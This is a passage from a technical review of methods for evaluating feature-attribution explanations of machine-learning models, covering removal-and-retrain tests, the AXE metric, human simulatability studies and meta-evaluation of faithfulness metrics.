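SHAP's values would also change, from (2, 3) to (5, 1), if it used (0, 2) as its reference values. In this example, SHAP therefore scores best whenever it uses the same reference values as the test. If they differ, the explanation scores lower because it and the test measure changes from different starting points.

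The problem also affects real networks. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 ways of replacing pixels, including noise, a constant colour, a local average and shuffling. The ranking of methods by deletion score depended heavily on which replacement was used.

They also prove that, even for a linear model, the best method can depend on how the test removes features. If the test replaces removed features with zero, methods that report each coefficient times the feature's value, such as Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, get the best possible deletion score. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the model's output changes by half the coefficient on average, whatever the feature's value, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best. This is the same conflict between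 contributions and slopes as in the example of the two investments.

Rankings by insertion score were much steadier, but this is because insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, and on average 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. Deletion starts from the real photograph and gets most of its score from fairly realistic images.

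A good replacement should erase information while keeping the image realistic, and none of the existing replacements did both well. A generative model can put back the information the test was supposed to remove. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow.

Picard and colleagues propose building a separate replacement image for each network. They adjust an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero, so that the image contains no evidence for any class. This gave a better balance between erasing information and staying realistic. But the image is still a chosen reference and may not suit every purpose. A refused loan applicant, for example, may want to be compared with approved applicants rather than with an input that contains no evidence for either decision.

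### Does a test favour the explainer that resembles it?

Rawal and colleagues argue that many removal tests are circular. Suppose a test measures the squared error of a linear approximation over some neighbourhood of altered inputs. An explainer that fits its surrogate to the same neighbourhood with the same loss minimises that error by definition, so no other linear explanation can score better. Depending on the neighbourhood, the explainer with the lowest error is LIME, plain gradients or SHAP.

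Yeh and colleagues had already proved similar results for infidelity, but they presented them as a strength because one formula could unify existing methods and produce new ones. For images, for example, they chose alterations that remove square patches, then derived the explanation with the lowest infidelity for those patches.

In the worked model, the choice of alterations determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. The table gives the infidelity of three attributions after conversion to slopes, with reference values of (1, 1).

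| Contributions | One feature removed at a time | Both removed together | All three removals, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effects: (3, 4) | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |
| SHAP: (2, 3) | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Least-squares fit to all three: (2.33, 3.33) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A different attribution scores best in each column. When the test removes both features together, any attribution that adds up to 5 gets a perfect score, including (0, 5) and (5, 0).

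Rawal and colleagues describe PGI as interchangeable with LIME, except that it uses absolute instead of squared errors. This overstates the similarity, because PGI uses only the ranking of features and never compares the model with a linear surrogate. But PGI also favours a particular explainer, one that ranks features by how much the output changes when noise is added to them.

Their experiment with deceptive models gives some evidence that tests can share the weaknesses of explainers. They used the attack by Slack and colleagues to build models that discriminate by race or gender but cause LIME or SHAP to attribute the predictions to an irrelevant feature. They then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others the irrelevant one. PGI failed to rate the accurate explanations as better in 3 of 10 cases, and PGU failed in 7. For one lending model, PGI scored the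 accurate explanations at 0.032 and the false ones at 0.148. PGI did rate the accurate explanations as better in the other seven cases, so a model that deceives an explainer does not always mislead a test that resembles it.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* suggests a reply to the charge of circularity. An attribution vector has no definite meaning until someone decides whether to read it as a prediction of output changes, a ranking, or a selection of important features. A test has to assume one of these readings, and an explainer designed for that reading should do well on it. What evaluators need to justify is which reading they test.

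The paper's case study is a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing which reasons to give when a lender refuses a loan. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. The paper shows that this procedure maximises a version of faithfulness correlation that uses Shapley weights. A lender that evaluated its refusal notices with this version would always get the highest possible score, because the test and the procedure rank reasons identically.

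The choice of reference can be justified on grounds other than mathematics. For example, the official interpretation of the US lending rules gives two example methods, one that compares the applicant with the average of all applicants and another that uses the average of those at or slightly above the passing score. Once a lender has justified its reference this way, a test can check how accurately the software computes attributions relative to it, but a good result cannot show that the lender chose the right reference.

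### Retraining to deal with unrealistic inputs

Removing features often produces inputs unlike any in the training data. If the model's accuracy then falls, the cause may be the missing information or simply the strangeness of the input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the two:

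1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better attribution method.

They trained five networks for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed. On ImageNet, accuracy was 76.68% with intact images. Removing 90% of pixels at random reduced it to 0.5% without retraining and to 63.53% with retraining. The retrained networks could still classify most images from the remaining pixels, so most of the drop without retraining came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network.

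Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

Hooker and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. Testing LIME with their retraining procedure would be very slow, because the procedure needs an explanation for every training image. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took ten minutes per image. At that rate, a computer like theirs would take about 24 years to explain ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

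Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained network is not the one the attributions explain, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose a bank's model relies on debt and ignores monthly repayments, which carry almost the same information. Attributing its predictions to debt is correct, but after debt is removed, a new model can use repayments and predict just as well. Hooker and colleagues remove features at several levels in the hope of seeing accuracy drop sharply once all the redundant ones are gone. Such a drop reveals redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which of the redundant features the original model used.

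### The shape of the removed region

Retraining also introduces a new source of error. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can give away the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so the test removes it, but the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

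They express the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For class C, altered image x′ and removal mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape. The final term cancels the mask's contribution if the missing pixels can't be identified from the image, but it is zero if a fixed colour marks them clearly.

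This leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on complete images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes removed pixels harder to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12, and adds a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

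The new filling made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first, then by removing the least important first. With retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 for a fixed colour and 0.61 for the new filling. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings when they used the new filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining was 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which saves about 99% of the computing time.

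Greater consistency is useful, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is correct. ROAD also fills in missing pixels from the surrounding image, so some of the information the test is supposed to remove can remain, as in the husky example.

Blurring an attribution map also tends to improve its score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied two simple filters to the maps without using the model or the images. They compared scores across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

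| Test | Comparisons improved by a maximum filter | Comparisons improved by Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many of the individual improvements were small. Song and colleagues prove that such filters cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not by itself show that a map is more informative. But a map can become more accurate without gaining information. For example, if a method gets every sign wrong, reversing the signs corrects the map without adding information. Blurring could similarly make a map more accurate by reducing noise.

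Their comparison of two random masks is stronger evidence of bias, because neither mask depends on the model. On photographs of birds, a retrained network kept 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. ROAR therefore gives better scores to attribution methods that mark compact regions. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

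### Keeping the important features instead

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that negative attributions explain many of ROAR's surprising results. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain and can still help a retrained network identify the class.

A pixel can lower a class's probability while raising that class's raw score. Suppose a pixel adds 1 to the score for "kite" and 2 to the score for every other class. The probability of "kite" falls, so the pixel gets a negative attribution, although it is part of the bird and useful for recognising it.

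One solution is to remove features in order of absolute attribution. Another is to keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, which Cai and colleagues call KEAR. To reduce computation, their KAFT-C variant keeps the original network and adjusts only its final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also partly addresses the objection that retraining produces a different model, because the layers that extract features stay the same.

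In tests on three small image datasets, every method did worse than random under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues had found. Integrated Gradients ranked anywhere from best to worst, depending on the dataset. Under the tests that keep important features, it always ranked first. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features, but rejected the approach because it barely distinguished between the methods.

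Cai and colleagues regard the new ranking as a success because it matches theory. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and plain gradients because it compares the input with an explicit baseline. But their tests replace features with that same baseline, the kind of match that Rawal and colleagues call circular. Cai and colleagues defend the match by arguing that a different baseline would bias the test. This argument holds for comparing methods that share a baseline, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral for gradients, which have none.

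A shared baseline doesn't guarantee a high score, however. On ImageNet, they measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing important features (larger is better). Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 on a ResNet50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, while a smoothed version scored about 30 on both. They suggest interactions may be one cause. For (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. SHAP also gives both zero, because each feature adds 1 if it joins first and subtracts 1 if it joins second.

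### Rewarding smaller explanations

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* that deletion and insertion scores can't distinguish a focused explanation from one that highlights far too much. In their example, two maps of the same image both get a deletion score of 0.118, although one highlights about 25% of the image and the other about 89%.

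Their metric, MSI (Minimality-Sufficiency Integration), subtracts a penalty for size:

MSI = base score − share of the image highlighted

The base score rises when the network predicts well from the highlighted pixels and badly from the rest. It also includes shortened versions of the insertion and deletion curves. The two maps have nearly equal base scores, but the smaller map has an MSI of 0.617 and the larger one −0.019.

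The penalty can make a map easier to read but can work against faithfulness. If a network uses most of an image, an accurate map must highlight most of it and will lose points. MSI also needs a threshold for deciding which pixels count as highlighted, and Singh and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest score.

Singh and colleagues then trained an explainer, LAX, on an approximation of MSI. LAX adds a small module to a frozen network and trains the module to produce masks that hide as much of the image as possible while still letting the network predict correctly. They report that LAX beats rival methods on several metrics. Its success on MSI is weak evidence of faithfulness because LAX was trained for nearly the same objective, and other metrics that hide pixels may reward similar masks. Trained masks can also leak the class through their shape. Rong and colleagues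 note that Jethani et al. had already found this problem in explainers of this kind.

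## Can an explanation be judged by how well it lets one predict the model?

Removal tests run the model on altered inputs, many of them unrealistic. Rawal and colleagues propose a test that uses only real inputs, called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). An explanation scores well if the features it ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. The test is motivated by user studies, which suggest that a useful explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour.

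### How AXE works

Rawal and colleagues start from three principles for scoring explanations:

- Local contextualization: the best explanation can differ from one input to another.
- Model relativism: the best explanation can differ from one model to another.
- On-manifold evaluation: the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the score.

By these standards, coefficient answer keys fail on local contextualization, object masks on model relativism, and PGI and PGU on on-manifold evaluation.

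AXE scores a set of explanations in five steps:

1. For one row of the dataset, take the n features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Ignore all other columns.
3. Find the k rows nearest to this one on the remaining columns.
4. Predict the model's output for this row from its outputs for those k rows.
5. Repeat for every row, using that row's own explanation, and report the share of correct predictions.

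The score uses the model's outputs for the neighbours, not their true labels, so it measures how well the explanation lets one predict the model, even when the model is wrong. To avoid choosing n, one can repeat the procedure for every n and take the area under the curve. The printed algorithm doesn't exclude a row from its own neighbours, but an implementation should, because with k = 1 almost any explanation would otherwise get a perfect score.

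Rawal and colleagues apply AXE to the diabetes patient whose four explanations disagreed. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scores 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each score appears to be the share of the five neighbours that have the same prediction as the patient. If so, SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour, and only an average over many patients could show which method is better.

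AXE uses only the ranking of features by the absolute size of their attributions. Reversing the sign of every attribution leaves the score unchanged, so AXE can't detect an explanation that would lead an applicant to change a feature in the wrong direction.

### The four-cluster example

To show why AXE should work, Rawal and colleagues drew 5,000 points around each of the four centres (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). Their model returns 1 when x1 is positive and 0 otherwise, so it ignores x2. They scored two explanations of the prediction at (2, 2), each naming one feature.

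If the explanation names x1, the nearest points have x1 close to 2. They come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always returns 1, so the score is about 1. If the explanation names x2, the nearest points come from the two upper clusters. The model returns 1 for one of these clusters and 0 for the other, so the score is about 0.5.

AXE ranked the correct explanation higher for every k from 1 to 10,000. PGI was zero for both explanations until the noise was large enough to move x1 across the boundary, two units away. Noise that large also made the altered points less likely to resemble the data.

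AXE's scores also depend on the data. Suppose a lender approves applications when x1·x2 is at least 4, and we score explanations of the approval at (2, 3) with n = 1. If both features are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and are independent, the lender approves two thirds of applicants with x2 near 3 but only half of those with x1 near 2, so ranking x2 first scores better. If x2 instead runs from 2 to 4, with the same model and input, the lender approves everyone with x1 near 2, and ranking x1 first scores better.

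### Misleading explanations

Rawal and colleagues also ran AXE on the deceptive models on which PGI failed in 3 of 10 cases and PGU in 7. These models were built for one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. On realistic inputs they decide by gender or race alone, but they cause LIME or SHAP to report a harmless feature.

AXE scored the honest explanations higher (0.955 to 1.000) than the misleading ones (0.680 to 0.765) in all 10 cases.

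This is an advantage over PGI and PGU, but the test was easy for AXE. A single feature determined almost every prediction on real inputs, so that feature was bound to predict the output well. Most models combine many features, so their best explanation will have a smaller lead over the others.

Scores around 0.7 for features that the models ignored also show that 0.5 is not always the right baseline. If a model gives 75% of people the same output, a feature unrelated to that output still scores 0.625 with one neighbour and about 0.75 when many neighbours vote. Correlation with race or gender could also raise the score. AXE scores are therefore easier to interpret alongside the score of a randomly chosen feature.

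### Features that predict the output but play no part in it

The main objection to AXE is that a feature can predict the model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose we delete the clusters at (−2, 2) and (2, −2) from the example. In the remaining data, x1 and x2 almost always have the same sign. An explanation that names x2 now scores about 1, the same as one that names x1, although the model still ignores x2.

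An unused feature can even score higher than the ones the model uses. Suppose a bank's model adds each applicant's card debt and car loan and rejects anyone whose total is above a limit. If the dataset also has a column for this total, which the model doesn't use, that column alone predicts every decision. With n = 1, AXE scores an explanation that names the unused total higher than one that names either debt.

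In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the three principles to a Rashomon set, a group of models that make similar predictions. They argue that explanations should differ when such models work differently inside and match when they differ only on unrealistic inputs. The paper reports only the same ten comparisons as before.

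AXE achieves the second aim because it never uses unrealistic inputs, but it cannot fully achieve the first. It uses only a model's outputs on the dataset, so if two models agree on every row, any explanation gets the same score for both. In the two-cluster data, AXE cannot distinguish a model that uses only x1 from one that uses only x2. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models in the set that make different predictions, which is a narrower claim than saying it reveals different mechanisms. Conditional SHAP has the same limitation when features carry the same information.

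Someone who wants to forecast the model's decisions about similar people can rely on a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses, but an applicant who wants to change the decision cannot. If the model uses debt and the explanation lists monthly repayments, the applicant might spread the loan over more years, which would lower the repayments without changing the debt or the score.

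### Sparse neighbourhoods and other limits

A low AXE score doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature either. If a model returns 1 when x1 and x2 have the same sign, each feature alone scores about 0.5 on the four clusters, as an irrelevant feature would. The two together score about 1, so trying several values of n helps.

As the number of features grows, the nearest rows get farther from the input. Suppose 1,000 rows are spread evenly, and a box around the input must hold five of them. With one feature, the box covers 0.5% of that feature's range. With four features it must cover about 27% of each range, and with ten features about 59%. The neighbours may then lie on the other side of a decision boundary, and a good explanation can score badly because there is too little data near the input.

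Which rows are nearest also depends on the units. If income is in euros and job history in years, income dominates the distance unless someone rescales the columns. With a two-valued feature such as gender, thousands of rows can tie for nearest, and the software has to choose among them.

Rawal and colleagues define AXE for yes-or-no classifiers on tabular data. The algorithm allows other measures of error, so it could be adapted to numerical predictions. Adapting it to images is harder, because two photographs that match on a few pixels may have nothing else in common.

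### LIME's studies with people

AXE predicts the model's outputs with a nearest-neighbour rule. A more direct test has the predictions made by people, who have limited memory and their own expectations about how a model should behave. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three human studies of LIME, but none asked participants to predict the model's outputs.

In the best-known study, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, then showed them the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

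| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students became much better at spotting the planted flaw. However, the study had no control group, so some of them might have noticed the snow on a second look without LIME. The drop in trust was the right response only because the model was bad, and the study doesn't show whether LIME would have preserved trust in a good one.

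The second study asked people without machine learning expertise to choose between two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. The original classifier scored 94.0% on held-out newsgroup posts but 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. The other, trained on data without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Someone who looked only at held-out accuracy would have chosen the original, which did worse on the web pages.

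Each setting had 100 participants, who saw explanations from both classifiers side by side. Most chose the better classifier, whether the explanations came from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words one at a time, though LIME did better. Participants could succeed by judging plausibility and preferring the classifier with the more sensible words. This worked here because the better classifier did rely on more sensible words.

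In the third study, participants marked words that the original classifier should stop using, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages, which the participants never saw, rose over three rounds that took about 11 minutes in total. Of the three studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that LIME is useful, because it measures an improvement in the model rather than people's opinions of it. But the study had no comparison group that chose words from a plain list, so it can't show how much of the gain came from LIME.

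### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tasks to test whether explanations make models more simulatable. In forward simulation, participants study examples and then predict the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input.

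The design ruled out some easy ways to score well. In the forward task, participants saw explanations only while studying, because LIME's explanation includes a predicted probability that would reveal the answer. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help. Participants also made predictions before seeing any explanations, which gave a baseline.

The 32 students gave more than 2,100 responses. On tabular income data, LIME raised their accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average baseline of about 71%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points, which could easily be chance. None of the four other methods had a clear effect on either kind of data when the two tasks were combined.

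The tabular result is encouraging but may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.014, and it was the only significant result among ten combinations of method and data. Even if none of the ten had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 13%, assuming independent tests.

A LIME explanation can fail to show that changing a few words will flip the model's prediction. In one example, a model rated a film review positive, then switched to negative after three words were changed. LIME had listed all three, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the surrogate's constant term was 0.91. Removing all three would have changed the surrogate's score by less than 0.12, too little to suggest that the prediction would flip.

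Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more correct predictions. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, although it hardly improved participants' predictions there.

### Husky and wolf with control groups

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that Hase and Bansal's participants always made their first predictions without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement. In their own study of 1,150 people, each person saw only one kind of explanation or none. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples, then predicted the model's output for seven new images shown without explanations.

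Participants should not see the explanation during the test, because a map that highlighted the left side of the image for "wolf" and the right side for "husky" would let them predict the model's output perfectly without learning anything about the model.

Another control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the model, to test whether any highlighting helps simply by making people pay attention. The scores below are accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, combined over the three rounds.

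| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The husky result confirms that attribution maps can reveal a bias of this kind, although the study didn't include LIME or SHAP. No method helped on the fox images, which come from ImageNet. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. A viewer can learn almost everything about the wolf classifier from seeing the snow highlighted, but can't tell from a highlighted fox's ear whether its shape, colour or texture mattered.

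The researchers also compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by deletion scores, and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. This may be partly because deletion scores are unreliable. But even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to a person. For example, nobody could use a complete list of a network's weights to predict its next output.

### Recent studies of SHAP

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, assigned 236 people to four groups. One group saw no explanation of a random forest's predictions of Dutch house prices, one saw SHAP values, and two saw counterfactual explanations, which show how the features would have to change to produce a different prediction. The counterfactuals gave single values in one of these two groups and ranges in the other.

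The participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's predictions. For another 20 houses, they estimated both the price and the model's prediction before seeing either. Finally, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves.

SHAP values did not significantly improve results in any of these tasks compared with giving no explanation. Ranges helped people estimate prices when they could see the prediction, and made them choose the model more often when they had all the information about a house. But no kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the model. Ten features and 20 examples may have been too much to learn from in one sitting, so the study doesn't show that SHAP values could never help.

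Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, a 2026 paper on written explanations, language-model judges saw SHAP values and predicted whether a change in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. However, the correct answer was "higher" for 28 of the 60 questions, so always giving that answer would have scored 47%. Every judge saw the SHAP values, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language-model simulators can bypass the explanation.

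### Confidence without accuracy

People's ratings of explanations are easier to collect than their predictions of a model's output, and the ratings often improve. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts that explain a model's behaviour, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and of their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These ratings don't show whether the text helped participants predict the model's output better.

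*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and performance in fraud detection and other risk decisions. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's score, either with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

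None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, which depended far more on how wrong the model's score was. Several made participants more confident. Conditional Shapley values had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58. Improving accuracy is a harder test for an explanation than helping people predict the model, because an explanation can faithfully describe a mistaken prediction without alerting the analyst to the mistake.

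The usual metrics did not predict people's opinions either. Shapley values with a reference of zero had the best deletion score of the eight versions, but participants found them the least clear. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such metrics to debug explanations, and testing separately whether the explanations help their intended users.

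## Which score should be believed when metrics disagree?

Two faithfulness metrics can disagree about the same explanation even when neither is flawed. In the worked model, comprehensiveness gives a better score for ranking x2 first, while PGI gives a better score for ranking x1 first. Researchers have tested the metrics themselves since 2019. These tests expose some bad metrics, but they can't resolve a disagreement like this one, where neither metric is faulty.

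### Are the metrics consistent?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable if its results are consistent. Reliability, unlike validity, can be checked without knowing the correct attributions, and an unreliable metric can't be valid. The team had first tried models simple enough to supply correct attributions, but the results were a poor guide to more complex models.

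In one study, researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and produced attribution maps for its predictions with Deep SHAP, three other methods and an edge detector. They then scored the maps with removal tests, replacing pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

One of their checks asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. It uses Krippendorff's alpha:

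α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the metric ranks the methods the same way on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Even fairly consistent rankings can have a low alpha. With two methods and many images, a metric that puts the same method first on 80% of the images has an alpha of only 0.36, and one that does so on 60% has an alpha of 0.04.

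Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics could be unreliable on individual images, gave scores that were affected by implementation details, and did not measure the same underlying property. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) reuses alpha and proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how networks are trained. That may improve a benchmark, but it doesn't help someone whose network is already trained.

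A low alpha does not always mean the metric is flawed, since a method may really explain some images better than others. Another of the checks, which *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also adopts, can instead make a flawed metric look good. It favours metrics on which the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image. But if a network's output drops sharply on some images whichever pixels are removed, every method will score well on those images, and the metric is then mostly measuring the image.

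*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 14 metrics and eight datasets, with 256 images from each. Most pairs of metrics were only weakly correlated. Versions of the same metric that used different replacement pixels had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet, and Gevaert and colleagues concluded that these versions are largely redundant. However, they calculated the correlations across images, one method at a time. An image that scores well with one replacement tends to score well with another, but the ranking of the methods can still change.

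The best method also depended on the data. On most metrics, Deep SHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but it did worse on more than half of the handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise measuring again for each new use instead of relying on a published ranking.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests a metric by altering the input or the network's weights. The metric's score should barely change if the alteration leaves the prediction almost unchanged, but should change clearly if the alteration is disruptive. The paper motivates this test with a network that classifies digits pasted onto photographs, for which plain gradients ranked first or last among three explanation methods, depending on the faithfulness metric.

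Passing this kind of test would not resolve such a conflict. If the input to the worked model moves from (2, 3) to (2.05, 2.95), removing x2 still lowers the output by about 4, more than removing x1 does, and x1 still has the larger slope. Comprehensiveness and PGI barely change and still disagree.

### Scoring explanations that explain nothing

A metric should give a bad score to a map that has nothing to do with the model. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine real methods and three dummies: random numbers, an edge detector and a blurred spot in the middle of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

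None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies badly. One ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. The high rank is partly understandable, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central spot can cover pixels the network uses. That explanation doesn't apply to random numbers, yet two removal tests, Pixel Flipping and Selectivity, ranked them well on one of the networks.

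Selectivity, which removes patches of pixels in order of importance, was the faithfulness metric least affected by the choice of replacement pixels. Stassin and colleagues ranked methods using black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of methods and 0 when they agree on half. For Selectivity, τ stayed above 0.85. For some other metrics it fell below 0.2, so more than 40% of the pairs changed order. Yet Selectivity could still give random numbers a good score, which is good evidence that a metric can be reliable without being valid.

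Dummy attributions can reveal flaws in other kinds of metric too. Random numbers did well on tests that randomise the network's weights, because those tests reward maps that change, and a random map changes every time. Two stability metrics gave good scores to the central spot simply because it stays the same.

### Five metrics on tabular data

Most of this work concerns images and older networks. In 2026, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* applied five metrics to LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time. Pereira and colleagues trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets. These are the averages for models with F1 scores of 90% to 95%, on rows that every model classified correctly:

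| Metric | Good score | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | high | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.824 |
| Selectivity | low | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.530 |
| Average sensitivity | low | 0.181 | 1.362 | 0.641 |
| Maximum sensitivity | low | 0.172 | 2.592 | 3.531 |

Feature ablation easily scores highest on the faithfulness estimate, which correlates each attribution with the effect of removing that feature. That effect is almost what feature ablation computes, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. They consider Selectivity the fairer comparison, and the three methods are nearly tied on it.

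The two sensitivity rows also show how much scores depend on implementation. LIME's maximum sensitivity is lower than its average, which is impossible for a single set of numbers. The two metrics must have been computed with different random alterations or on different scales, so the rows are not directly comparable.

The fifth metric, complexity, measures how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions. Its largest possible value is the logarithm of the number of features, about 1.4 for the smallest dataset and 7.5 for the largest. Its correlation of 0.71 with the number of features is therefore expected, and raw complexity scores are not very informative when datasets have different numbers of features.

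### Three metrics, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega give a cleaner example of conflict in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, each present or absent, and the output is 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one is removed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attributions.

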